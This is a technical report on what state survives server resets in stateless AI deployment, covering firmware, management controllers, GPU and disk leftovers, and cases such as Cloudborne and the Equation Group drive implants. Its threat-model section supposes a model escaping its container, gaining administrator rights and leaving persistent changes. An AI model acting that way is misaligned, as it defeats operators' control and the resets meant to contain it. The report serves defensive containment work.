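# What survives a reset in stateless AI deployment

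## What a reset is meant to remove, and where a server keeps state

In a stateless deployment, every run of an AI model starts from the same known software and weights, and nothing carries over from earlier runs. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Between runs, the operator resets the server by stopping the model, erasing what the run left behind, restoring the software from a trusted copy, rebooting the machine, reloading the weights and checking the result. Data-centre administrators have worked in a similar way for years, rebuilding servers from a standard image because that is easier than repairing them one by one. In AI security, the purpose of the reset is to undo any change that an intruder, or the model itself, has made to the server.

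Language models suit resets because using a model does not change its weights, unless the system keeps training while in use. During inference, the work of producing answers from a finished model, the processors read the weights, combine them with the user's input and write intermediate results into working memory. A model reloaded from a good copy therefore has exactly the abilities it had before. Most of the data that does change during a run is disposable. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists the uses of the fast memory attached to AI processors: caching local data, caching model parameters, and holding the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to process earlier text again. An operator can rebuild all of these from copies kept elsewhere.

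Weights can still change if somebody edits them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that an attacker with access to an AI system can modify the model's parameters to get the behaviour they want. Reloading undoes an edit made on the server but not one made to the stored copy, which is one reason Smith and Ingram recommend cryptographic checksums (short fingerprints that change if the file changes) or digital signatures for models obtained from elsewhere.

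### Leftover data and persistence

A perfect reset would return the server to the same known starting state whatever had happened before. If S is the state at the end of a run, R the reset and S₀ the starting state, then R(S) = S₀ for every possible S. No real procedure restores S₀ exactly. Most of the remaining differences are harmless to the next run but some are not, so it helps to have separate terms for the two kinds.

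Leftover data are bytes from an earlier run that are still on the machine. Persistence means that something an intruder or a model wrote survives a reset in a form that can affect later runs. Leftover data become persistence only if something reads them and acts on them. For example, a fragment of last week's conversation may remain in a part of the disk that the new operating system treats as empty. This is a privacy problem because someone who took the disk might recover the fragment, but it doesn't affect later runs because nothing reads it.

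Code in a component's firmware is at the other extreme. Firmware is the software that a hardware component runs for itself at every start, usually from its own flash memory. An implant there, meaning malicious code placed in a component to persist, runs again without further help.

Settings and records fall between these. A setting contains no code, but it can change how the next run begins. NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System*, a manual for its DGX AI servers, warns that reinstalling the operating system does not change two such settings: the encryption of the data drives and the configuration of MIG, a feature that divides one GPU into several isolated ones. A hardware log is more passive, since it has no effect until a program, or a model asked to diagnose the server, reads it. Files that later runs read on purpose, such as the notes an AI agent saves for itself, are the simplest form of persistence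 and require no weakness in the hardware.

### The places where state can sit

Whether something survives a reset depends first on the memory that holds it. Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, while non-volatile memory keeps them. Server makers publish lists of which parts are volatile, mainly for customers who must be sure a machine holds no secrets before it leaves the building. Dell's 2021 *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server, has dozens of entries. It lists main memory and the processors' caches as volatile and nearly everything else as non-volatile, including the front-panel chip that drives the status light.

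The division between volatile and non-volatile memory is not always clean. Dell counts the password for the server's startup settings as non-volatile because a battery powers the memory that holds it, which would normally lose its contents without power. The disk controller in the same server has 4 GB of volatile cache and 8 GB of flash. When the power fails, the controller copies the cache to the flash, so cutting the power saves that data.

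UEFI, which vendors often still call the BIOS, is the firmware that starts a server's main processor and loads its operating system. The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is off. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) lists its usual duties as remote power management, sensors, a text console and "virtual media", which presents a file to the server as if it were a disc in a drive. Cloudflare's engineers also used the BMC to read a GPU's temperature and the small memory that records the card's identity, so the BMC has its own wiring to the GPU.

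The network card, or NIC, connects the server to the network. A DPU is a network card with its own processors and operating system, in effect another computer inside the server. Programmable logic chips (CPLDs and FPGAs) do simpler jobs, such as switching on the power supplies in the right order. A root of trust is a small hardware part, assumed to be sound, that checks or measures everything started after it and can sign a report of what it measured (attestation).

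The table below draws mainly on Dell's list for the effect of power loss and on NVIDIA's manual for the effect of reimaging, which means erasing the disks and installing a fresh operating system. "Full power loss" means that no electricity reaches the server.

| Where | What it holds | Does full power loss clear it? | Does reimaging clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Running programs and their data | Yes | Only through the restart that goes with it |
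| GPU memory | Weights, caches, intermediate results | Yes | Only through the restart that goes with it |
| Operating-system disks | Operating system, programs, logs, home directories | No | Yes |
| Data disks | Cached files, sometimes user data | No | Only if the administrator chooses to reformat them |
| UEFI flash | The firmware that starts the main processor (32 MB in Dell's server) | No | No |
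| UEFI settings | Startup options and passwords | No | No, apart from startup entries that an installer may add |
| BMC working memory | The management software while it runs | Yes, though an ordinary shutdown does not | No |
| BMC flash | The BMC's firmware, accounts, settings and logs (about 8 GB) | No | No |
| GPU firmware and configuration memory | The GPU's own startup code, identity and settings | No | No |
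| NIC firmware | The card's operating code (8 MB for Dell's built-in network chip) | No | On NVIDIA's servers the installer updates some cards |
| DPU storage | The DPU's firmware and its own operating system | No | No |
| Disk-controller and drive firmware | Operating code and configuration | No | No |
| Small programmable chips, voltage regulators, power supplies | Power sequencing, operating parameters, small programs | No | No |
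| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common root of trust | Encryption keys | No | No |

Some rows come from other documents because Dell's statement leaves out optional parts and has no entries for the GPUs themselves. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Letter of Vloatility* confirms that the network cards have onboard flash for firmware, and refers the customer to NVIDIA for the full memory list for each part number. An operator who wants a complete map of one server therefore has to combine information from several vendors.

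These chips are also harder to clear than a flash memory stick. In its statement for a different server, the PowerEdge XR12, Dell describes a separate 4 MB flash chip for the UEFI settings and writes that clearing it is "not possible with any utilities or applications"; the server does not work if the chip's contents are damaged. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* for one of its servers lists the CPLD as non-volatile and erasable with a programmer, a device that writes to the chip directly. These restrictions apply to erasing, and for most of these chips the vendor provides a way to overwrite the contents with a good copy.

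Dell also records whether user programs or the operating system can write to each memory in normal operation. It lists main memory, the TPM, the built-in network chip and the power supplies as writable, and UEFI flash, BMC flash and the disk controller as not writable. These entries describe intended use, so an intruder with administrator rights might still be able to change a part listed as not writable.

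### Kinds of reset, from shallow to deep

The word "reset" covers operations that remove very different amounts of state. Starting a new process removes the least. The operating system stops the program that served the model, takes back its memory and starts the program again. The new process has no access to conversations held in that memory. Files on disk remain, as does any other program the earlier run started.

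Creating a new container or virtual machine is a more thorough reset. A container runs software with its own view of the file system on a shared operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own operating system on a simulated computer. Discarding either one and creating a fresh copy from an image removes whatever the run wrote inside it. Directories that the operator has connected from outside survive, as does the host, which is the underlying machine with its own operating system, disks and hardware. This reset is enough unless something escaped from the container, in which case the new container starts on a compromised machine.

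Reimaging replaces the host's operating system. NVIDIA says this takes between 15 and 60 minutes on a DGX server and erases everything on the operating-system drives. The administrator chooses from a menu whether to reformat or preserve the data drives. NVIDIA suggests moving files there beforehand to keep them, which is sensible for ordinary maintenance but the opposite of what a security reset requires. The same installation image can also start a minimal operating system that runs entirely in memory and writes nothing to the disks. NVIDIA offers that mode only for debugging, without drivers, but it shows that a server can run without an installed system.

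Reimaging also depends on parts that it does not clean. In NVIDIA's remote procedure, the administrator logs in to the BMC, presents the installer as virtual media and restarts the server. Cisco's guide to its C885A M8 GPU server (2026) describes the same method. For large installations, it gives the alternative of network boot (PXE), in which the server fetches its starting software over the network. In each case the existing UEFI firmware starts the installer, so the clean operating system arrives through components whose condition nobody has yet checked.

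A full power cycle empties volatile memory, but servers have more than one kind of "off". NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, written for the DGX H100 and H200, separates three operations according to which new firmware each one brings into effect:

- Restarting the BMC activates new BMC firmware and leaves the main server alone.
- Power-cycling the chassis by command activates new UEFI firmware and new firmware in the GPU tray, the removable unit that holds the GPUs and the chips connecting them.
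- Cutting the mains supply, by unplugging every power supply or switching them off at an external unit, activates everything, including the roots of trust and the CPLDs.

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* repeats the scheme for the newer model. The BMC has to keep running while the server is off because it switches the server back on. A server that an administrator has "powered off" remotely is therefore still partly on, and the BMC's working memory keeps its contents. For a security reset, only cutting mains power should count as a full power cycle.

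Reflashing means overwriting a component's firmware with a known good copy. It can remove what reimaging and power loss leave behind, but it works one component at a time and is slow. For the August 2026 release of B300 firmware, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* estimates 1 hour 49 minutes to update the main board's components one after another, or about 35 minutes in parallel, plus 11 minutes for the GPU tray. A CPLD takes longest, at half an hour, while the BMC takes 24 minutes and UEFI takes 9. The appropriate restart must follow. For example, if an operator reflashes a root of trust and then only power-cycles the chassis, the old version keeps running.

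Running a firmware update does not always reflash the card. NVIDIA's manual for its ConnectX-8 network card describes a tool that queries each card for its firmware version, reports which cards need an update, and upgrades those if the user confirms. That suits maintenance but leaves a gap in a reset, because the tool relies on the version each card reports, and reflashing is meant to replace firmware whose reports are not yet trusted.

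Replacing hardware is the last resort. It removes whatever the old part contained, including changes to the circuitry that no software could reach, but the new part has its own history.

A thorough reset has to combine several of these operations, because a deeper one does not always clear everything a shallower one does. "Deeper" means only that an operation reaches parts lower in the machine. Cutting mains power clears the BMC's working memory, which reimaging leaves alone, but it does not erase the disks as reimaging does. Reflashing the UEFI chip leaves files in home directories intact.

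### Counting the parts of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's manuals for the DGX B300, a current server with eight GPUs, allow a rough count of what reimaging leaves untouched. *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* shows an example inventory from NVIDIA's update tool, with 70 lines, one for each item of firmware in the machine. Eight of these are InfoROMs, small memories that hold a GPU's configuration data. NVIDIA notes that an administrator cannot update the InfoROMs through the BMC from the ordinary firmware images, and excluding them leaves 62 items.

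| Group | Lines | Does reimaging touch them? |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 10 | Yes, at most |
| GPUs | 8 | No |
| Entries labelled SMA (8 for GPU modules, 4 for network cards) | 12 | No |
| Power supplies | 12 | No |
| Roots of trust | 7 | No |
| CPLDs and FPGA | 5 | No |
| Switch chips and their management NIC | 5 | No |
| BMCs (one for the server, one for the GPU tray) | 2 | No |
| UEFI | 1 | No |
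| **Total** | **62** | **10 at most** |

The right-hand column is based on one remark in NVIDIA's reimaging manual. On DGX servers, the installer updates the firmware on the ConnectX network cards, but "other system firmware is not updated". Reimaging therefore updates 10 of the 62 items and leaves the rest unchanged.

The count of ten may be too high. Eight of the lines are clearly ConnectX cards. The other two are labeled CX7NIC, but their version numbers begin with 32, as does that of the BlueField-3, a DPU, in the August release. If they are DPUs, the count is eight. NVIDIA also does not state whether the installer rewrites a card that already reports the current version.

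The total, however, is probably too low, because the August release notes list firmware for the solid-state drives, the TPM and an Intel network chip, none of which appears in the inventory. For the older DGX H100, NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* shows 66 lines, of which 12 are InfoROMs. None of the other 54 is a network card, so by the same rule reimaging touches nothing on the list.

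These numbers count inventory entries, and another vendor would divide its inventory differently. Cisco's tool for its GPU server lists six entries: the BMC, UEFI, three FPGAs and the whole GPU tray. The layout of Cisco's firmware bundle still illustrates the same point. One folder holds firmware that administrators install through the BMC, including firmware for UEFI, the BMC and the FPGAs. Another holds firmware for the solid-state drives and the BlueField-3 cards, which they install from within the running operating system. They install the operating system itself separately, once the BMC and UEFI are up to date.

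Some of the 52 untouched items are likelier hiding places than others. The twelve power supplies run tiny programs with little access to the rest of the server, while the two BMCs are full computers with network connections. The eight GPUs take the same firmware image, so one good copy works for all of them. The drives are more trouble because their firmware varies. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists five drive models from three manufacturers for what customers buy as one product, and each model has its own firmware.

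### Three parties a reset may have to deal with

How deep a reset must go depends on who might have changed something. A remote intruder with administrator rights on the server controls the operating system completely and can read or alter anything on the disks or in memory. Reimaging removes those changes. But administrators also have legitimate ways to update firmware, as the manuals above describe, and the intruder can use any of those methods that the machine's protections do not block. Researchers and incident responders have documented implants in management controllers. A reset meant to remove this intruder's changes must therefore include the firmware, unless there is trustworthy evidence that the firmware has not changed.

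An attacker with physical access or a hand in the supply chain starts from a better position, because they can act before the first reset and alter what the reset relies on. A modified chip survives reflashing. Tampered software can enter the trusted copy, and each reset then reinstalls it. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software, using the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installation tool preferred the public index, so it fetched the malicious package, which sent the attackers user names, system files and the contents of home directories. If an operator had built a server image containing that package, every reset to the image would have restored the compromised software.

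Nation-states are the obvious candidates for this kind of work on hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a security level for AI systems that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. At that level, a reset can only be one measure among many, because it works only if the hardware and the trusted copy are sound.

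A model acting through its tools starts with the least access. A language model on its own only produces text, but Smith and Ingram note that an agent with access to a terminal can execute code. It may run harmful code because of an instruction an attacker wrote into a document or query, or because of its own training. The code normally runs inside a container with limited rights, and replacing the container removes what the code wrote there. The code would have to escape the container to reach the host's disks, and it would generally need administrator rights as well to reach firmware. A model with those rights is in the same position as the remote intruder, and removing its changes requires an equally deep reset.

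After a successful reset, an intruder has to break in again, but a reset of a model, however deep, ends with the operator restarting the same model from the same weights, with every tendency that training gave it. A successful reset removes what the model wrote and any progress it had made towards something that takes longer than one run. The behaviour may still recur if the same circumstances do.

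## Clearing memory and disks

Nearly everything a run writes ends up in main memory, GPU memory or the disks, so a reset starts there. Most failures at this step leave data behind that somebody with the right access could read. A few cause persistence, because the next run might load the leftover data. A method that reliably stops an old file from running may still fail to keep an old conversation secret, so the choice of method depends on which of these problems the operator is worried about.

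### Main memory

Main memory is made of DRAM chips, which hold each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the server has to recharge every cell many times a second. When the power fails, the recharging stops and each cell drifts towards the value that an empty capacitor represents, which is 0 or 1 depending on the cell's wiring. Even rare errors would disrupt a computer, so manufacturers make the recharging interval much shorter than the time most cells can hold their data.

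Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, measured how long computer memory keeps its contents without being recharged. They filled parts of the memory in six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a pseudorandom pattern, left it without recharging for various lengths of time and read it back. Their error rate was the number of changed bits divided by the number of bits measured. Fully faded memory has an error rate of about 50%, because half the bits of a random pattern already match the value to which their cells fade.

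At normal operating temperatures, between about 25 and 44 °C, the machine whose memory faded fastest lost everything in roughly 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. The last traces can take longer to disappear. The 1999 machine had an error rate of 41% after a minute without power and 50% after five minutes. Cold slows the process. At −50 °C, which the researchers reached with compressed-air duster, fewer than 1% of bits had typically changed after ten minutes. A memory module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost 0.17% of its bits.

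Halderman and colleagues used this effect to recover disk-encryption keys from several widely used products. Their strongest methods required physical access to the machine. An ordinary restart is a more common problem for a reset, because the memory stays powered and keeps its contents until something overwrites them. On the machines the researchers tested, the startup firmware generally overwrote only a few megabytes.

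Machines that support error-correcting memory, mainly servers and high-end desktops, did better. They cleared all of it at startup and offered no way to skip this, because such memory has to start in a known state. Otherwise, the first read of an unused area would raise a false error.

Two protections have spread since 2008. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, published a specification that lets an operating system have the firmware overwrite memory at the next start, in case the machine goes down before the operating system has wiped its secrets. Server processors from AMD and Intel can also encrypt main memory with a key they generate at each start and keep inside the processor. Halderman and colleagues expected such designs to prevent their attacks if the key disappeared at reset or power loss. But memory encryption is a startup setting, so the operator has to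 confirm that it is on.

Without memory encryption, the simplest precaution is to leave the mains power off for several minutes. This adds little time to a reset that already includes up to an hour of reimaging. Chilling the memory chips would make the precaution less effective, but that requires physical access, and anyone with that access could do worse things to the server.

### GPU memory

A GPU has a large main memory, usually called global memory, which holds the model's weights and the key-value cache. It also has small, fast areas called local memory, which hold the numbers a program is working on. Both lose their contents when the power is cut, but a GPU can switch programs without losing power, and some GPUs did not clear the memory in between.

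*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that one program could read what another had left in the local memory of a shared GPU, even when the two ran in separate containers. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers using two small programs, one that filled local memory with a known value and one that looked for that value.

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Response by January 2024 |
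|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Still investigating a fix |
| Apple | Yes, some devices | Fixed in the A17 and M3 processors; the M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes, some devices | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, some chips, according to Google | Fixed in a December 2023 software release |
| NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA | None needed |
| Arm | No, according to Arm | None needed |
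| Intel | The tests found no leak | None needed |

Earlier academic studies had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs, and Trail of Bits suggests that this experience may explain why the GPUs no longer leaked.

An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a high-end desktop graphics card, leaked about 5.5 MB each time a program ran a computation on it. Answering one query with a model of 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 MB, and the researchers reconstructed the model's answers from it with few errors. To keep the demonstration simple, they had modified the program that ran the model, replacing one routine with a more conventional version. They say a more complicated method would have worked without this change.

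In a stateless deployment, starting a new process or container, the two shallowest kinds of reset, may leave one user's data in GPU local memory, where the next program can read it. This leftover data can harm privacy, but it is not persistence, because the GPU does not run it and the next program to use that memory overwrites it.

AMD's fix arrived in stages. According to *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin AMD last revised in July 2025, the company created an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. The mode is off by default because it reduces performance, so administrators have to turn it on. The bulletin covers the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X data-centre products. The update that separates virtual machines on an MI300X came out in May 2024, and the equivalent for the MI210, which includes new firmware,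 is dated June 2025. For some desktop cards, AMD was still aiming for October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure.

A separate flaw affected global memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reports that Linux drivers for its GPUs did not sufficiently clear this memory, so a malicious program could read values another program had left there. Linux kernel 6.10 contains the fix. This flaw could be worse for language models because their weights and key-value cache are in global memory.

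Both bulletins cover clearing memory between programs. The LeftoverLocals bulletin contains no guarantee about what happens when an administrator resets a GPU without cutting its power, so an operator who relies on this kind of reset should test it or ask the vendor for a written statement. Cutting the power completely is safer, although it leaves the GPU's firmware unchanged.

### Why overwriting misses part of a solid-state drive

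Overwriting works well on a magnetic hard disk because new data normally go to the same physical place as the old. Solid-state drives use flash memory, which cannot be overwritten in place. A drive writes flash in small units called pages, and writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To restore the 1s, the drive has to erase a whole block at once, typically 64 to 256 pages.

The drive hides this from the server with a translation layer, firmware that keeps a map from the addresses the server uses to the physical pages. When the server overwrites a file, the drive writes the new version to a fresh page and updates the map. The old version stays in the flash until the drive eventually erases that block. Drives also contain more flash than their stated capacity, partly to give this process spare space, and the server has no address for the surplus.

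In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested this in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, using drives whose surplus ranged from 6% to 25% of the advertised capacity. They wrote a recognisable pattern to each drive, erased it by the method under test, took the drive apart and read the flash chips directly with equipment that cost $1,000 to build. In a preliminary trial with 1,000 small files, they found as many as 16 old copies of some files.

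None of the published procedures tested for overwriting individual files erased them reliably, and between 4% and 75% of the contents remained on ordinary solid-state drives. Overwriting the free space on one drive 100 times left at least 79% of the deleted data in place. Overwriting the whole drive worked much better, and two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes.

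Drives also have a built-in erase command, which the firmware carries out. The firmware can reach every block, so this ought to be the most dependable method. The researchers tried it on 12 drives:

| Result of the built-in erase command | Drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the drive reliably | 4 |
| Worked only if the drive's firmware had recently restarted; otherwise reported failure | 2 |
| Reported success but left all the data in place | 1 |
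| Impossible to check because the drive encrypts its data | 1 |
| Command not supported | 4 |

The drive that falsely reported success is the most important case for a reset. The server could still open its file system normally, so the next run could have read any file an intruder had left there. Old copies in surplus flash are much less serious, because the server cannot address them and a person would normally have to take the drive apart to read them.

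These drives are now 15 years old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. None of them supported a newer command, then still a draft standard, that erases every block containing user data. But Wei and colleagues concluded that buyers should test each implementation before trusting it. That advice applies equally to the newer command, because the firmware on two drives can differ even when the command has the same name.

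### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) is the usual American reference for erasing storage. Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced a 2014 version and kept three levels of erasure. The revision's July 2025 public draft defines each level by how hard it would be to recover the data.

*Clearing* a drive means overwriting or resetting every location that its user can address. This protects against someone who connects the drive to a computer and reads it in the ordinary way. *Purging* a drive makes data recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially usable. It usually relies on the drive's own commands to erase every block or destroy an encryption key. *Destroying* a drive, for example by melting or burning it, gives the same protection as purging but makes the drive unusable.

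The draft illustrates the difference between the first two levels, clearing and purging, with a drive that contains 1,024 GB of flash but offers the user 900 GB. Clearing covers the 900 GB, while a purge must also cover the other 124 GB, which may hold user data. Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend a purge instead of the old practice of overwriting hard disks many times with different patterns, because the extra passes add very little protection.

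The final version leaves most technical details to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, which describes how to erase particular kinds of storage. It also gives more attention to how an organisation can come to trust a vendor's erase command.

NIST wrote these levels to protect secrets, usually on drives about to leave an organisation or change hands. A reset also has to stop old files from affecting the next run. Clearing is normally enough for that, because the new operating system cannot load old data if no address the server can read contains any. Ordinary reimaging often does less than clearing. An installer that reformats a disk may write only a new, empty index and leave the old contents where recovery software could find them. If conversations or weights are sensitive, the operator should purge the drives before installing anything.

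Dell's disk controller saves its cache to flash when the power fails, and a controller of this type writes the saved data to the disks when power returns. Operators should therefore shut the server down cleanly before cutting the power, and erase the disks only after any interrupted writes have finished.

### Cryptographic erase

A purge that erases every block takes time, and repeated overwriting can be impractical. For some of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested, one overwrite in random order took 58 to 140 hours. Cryptographic erase avoids the wait by destroying the encryption key instead of erasing the data.

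A self-encrypting drive encrypts all data before writing it to flash and decrypts it when reading it back. To erase the drive, the firmware deletes the encryption key and generates a new one. The old data are still physically there, but decrypting them with the new key produces noise. To recover them, someone would have to break the encryption or guess the old key, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Erasing the drive this way typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever its size.

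Many drives add a second key that encrypts the first. Destroying either key is enough if no other copy of it exists, so Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that any backups must be destroyed too. They also advise against relying on cryptographic erase if somebody turned on encryption after sensitive data had reached the drive, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Self-encrypting drives may also leave some areas unencrypted, such as a section for programs that run before the operating system starts, and a reset needs to restore those areas separately.

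According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final revision also sets a minimum strength of 128 bits and calls for organisations to record how they handled the keys.

Destroying a key is harder to check than erasing data. One of the drives in the 2011 study finished its cryptographic erase in under a second, but the researchers could not tell whether the key was gone, because taking the drive apart would have shown only encrypted data either way. Given the errors they had found in other erase commands, Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers would implement this one correctly. They favoured a combined method called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block, so that an inspector can at least confirm the erasure. A reset can use both steps when there is time.

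The operating system can also encrypt the disk with a key that it generates at startup and never writes to disk. A power loss then effectively erases the disk. Apple's servers for AI requests do much the same, discarding their disk keys at each reboot. But the key is in main memory while the server runs, and Halderman's team recovered keys of this kind from memory that had briefly lost power. Anyone who recovers the key can read the disk, which is another reason to leave the power off for a few minutes or encrypt the memory as well.

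### Servers without disks

An operator can avoid most of these problems by using a server with no disks. The machine boots over the network, loads its operating system into main memory and reads the weights from remote storage. Anything the run writes locally is lost when the power is cut, unless it reaches one of the server's firmware or configuration chips. The operator no longer has to trust an erase command or worry about drive firmware.

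Servers that run entirely from memory depend more on the network. Each one has to fetch its weights again after every reset, and its logs are lost unless it sends them to another machine. The operating system also takes up some of the main memory. The central storage becomes a more valuable target, because a change there reaches every server that loads from it. If the servers can write to that storage, data can still survive a reset there.

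A compromise is to use local drives only as a cache for weights. After a reset, the server compares each cached file with a known checksum before using it, and discards any file that doesn't match. This saves network traffic without requiring the operator to trust what is on the disk. The server has to check data it has already copied into memory, since a drive could return different contents on a second read.

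For a deployment that resets often, diskless servers seem the better choice wherever the network can handle the load. Erasing is still reasonable for machines that need local storage for speed, if the operator has tested the drives.

### Drive firmware and the Equation Group

Erasing a drive clears its data but not the firmware that manages it. This firmware runs on the drive's controller, a small computer, and determines what data the server receives when it reads an address. The firmware also carries out the erase command, so the command can be trusted only as much as the firmware.

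The best-known case became public in February 2015, when the security company Kaspersky Lab published *Equation Group: Questions and Answers*. While studying a very capable group of attackers, Kaspersky had found a malware module on victims' computers that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. An implant installed with the module survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it gave the attackers a storage area hidden from ordinary software.

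Kaspersky described the module as extremely rare. It found the module on only a few victims' machines and thought the group kept it for its most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances. The low count is consistent with a tool that is expensive, but also with one that is hard to detect. Kaspersky's researchers pointed out that most drives had commands for writing firmware but none for reading it back. They found the module because they had the software that installed it, not by inspecting drives. There was no general method of cleaning an affected drive, so the dependable remedy was to replace it.

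Signed firmware has since made this harder. The manufacturer signs each firmware image with a private key, and the drive checks the signature before it accepts an update. To install a modified image, an intruder with administrator rights would now also need the manufacturer's key, a flaw in the checking code or physical access to the drive. Some drives check the signature again each time they start, which helps protect against changes made by another route.

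A signature does not clean a drive compromised before the check existed, or show that the manufacturer's own code is free of flaws. Operators should therefore ask for both kinds of check when they buy drives, and ask about each model separately, because interchangeable drives in one server product can come from several manufacturers.

This is unlikely with most intruders, and erasing or removing the disks deals with what they are likely to have left. It is a greater concern where a state would want to steal the model weights. Drives cost little compared with an eight-GPU server, so replacing them after a suspected intrusion is an inexpensive precaution.

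### Confirming that memory and disks are clear

In the studies of main memory, GPU memory and solid-state drives, researchers wrote a known pattern, performed the operation that was supposed to remove it and then looked for the pattern. An operator can run the same basic test on each model of server before putting it into service, and again after changing its firmware or drivers. For main memory and GPU memory, the test should use the same restart procedure as the reset, because testing after a full power loss doesn't show whether data survives a restart that keeps the power on.

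A useful routine check for drives is to write marked data across the whole drive, run the erase command and read every address back. This would have caught the drive that reported success but kept all its data. It cannot find copies in surplus flash, which requires opening a sample drive and reading the chips. That test destroys the drive, so it belongs in the purchasing process rather than the reset.

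Chandramouli and Hibbard ask for less than this. They distinguish verification, which is checking whether the erasure finished without errors, from validation, which is deciding whether it was good enough for the data concerned. They consider it unnecessary to sample the drive's contents afterwards unless the organisation requires it. That is sensible for an organisation disposing of thousands of working drives from vendors it trusts. An operator who suspects an intruder has more reason to read the drive back, ideally from a freshly started system that the intruder never controlled.

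When clearing works, the next run finds no usable file or program from the previous run in memory or on the disks, and a purge also makes the old data unreadable to an outsider. The evidence for this depends partly on the drive's own firmware, because every read passes through it. It is worth recording the drive's model, serial number and firmware version with the erasure method and result. At a later reset, operators can then at least detect that the drive has been swapped, or that its reported firmware version has changed without an authorised update.

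## Restoring the management controller

A server with clean memory and disks may still have a compromised management controller (BMC). The BMC has some of the widest powers over the rest of the machine of any component that reimaging leaves unchanged. Attackers have used it to regain access to a server after its owners reinstalled the operating system.

### What a controller can do to its host

*Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, shows that a single login to a BMC lets someone control the server's power remotely, use its text console, keyboard, screen and mouse, update its firmware, and choose what it boots from. Administrators need these functions to repair a server that no longer starts, but an intruder can use them to install their own operating system.

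Some controllers can also reach the host's memory. Moore cites 2019 research on HPE and Dell controllers that could read it without any software running on the host. In the HPE case, the researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a machine locked by the destructive malware NotPetya. Dell's controllers also supply small disk volumes containing programs that the host runs before its operating system loads. An intruder who controls a BMC with these abilities could tamper with a freshly installed system or read data in main memory.

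The host can also reach the BMC. Maintenance software in the operating system connects to the controller over channels inside the server, many of which require no password. According to Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, the only remaining barrier to altered firmware is then the BMC's own check of an update's digital signature. Cloudflare describes a flaw in two BMC chip models, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, that lets the host read and write the controller's memory directly.

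An intruder or an escaped model with administrator rights on the host may therefore be able to change the BMC without using the management network.

Reimaging the host or replacing its disks does not undo such a change, because the BMC runs from its own flash. Restarting the host may not even restart the BMC.

### The Cloudborne experiment

Cloud companies rent out "bare-metal" servers, physical machines that one customer controls completely. When the customer leaves, the company wipes the machine and prepares it for somebody else. This procedure is much like the reset in a stateless deployment. In research published in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne, Eclypsium tested whether the procedure also restored the BMC.

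The researchers used SoftLayer, a service that IBM had bought in 2013. They picked a data centre with only a few servers of one type, which improved their chances of getting the same machine twice. The server took about 45 minutes to prepare and arrived with the latest BMC firmware from its manufacturer, Supermicro. The researchers recorded its serial numbers so they could recognise it later.

They then copied the BMC's firmware, changed one harmless bit in a text file's comment, and installed the altered copy with an ordinary update tool. According to Eclypsium, any customer could have done this without hacking skills. The researchers also created an extra BMC account with administrator rights. After returning the server, they rented others through a different customer account until they received one with the same serial number.

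| Item on the BMC | What the researchers found on the returned server | IBM's later procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra administrator account | Gone | Generates new passwords for the BMC |
| Altered firmware | Still there | Reflashes every BMC with factory firmware |
| Logs from the earlier rental | Still there | Erases all logs |
| Main ("root") password | Unchanged | Generates new passwords for the BMC |

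The missing account suggests that IBM's procedure cleaned part of the BMC's settings, but the procedure evidently did not rewrite the firmware. A version check would not have caught the change, because the altered copy differed from the latest official release by a single bit in a comment and so had the same version number. IBM (2019) responded by reflashing all BMCs before the next customer receives them, "including those that are already reporting up-to-date firmware".

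The surviving logs and password were smaller problems. A new customer could learn from the logs what the previous one had been doing, and the password would have made it easier for a former customer to get back into the machine.

IBM rated the vulnerability as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. IBM justified its rating by saying that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult, that it had no sign anyone had carried one out, and that each customer's BMCs were on a private network. Eclypsium replied that even a slow BMC can do serious harm, because it has more privileges than the host and can reach the host's files, memory and firmware.

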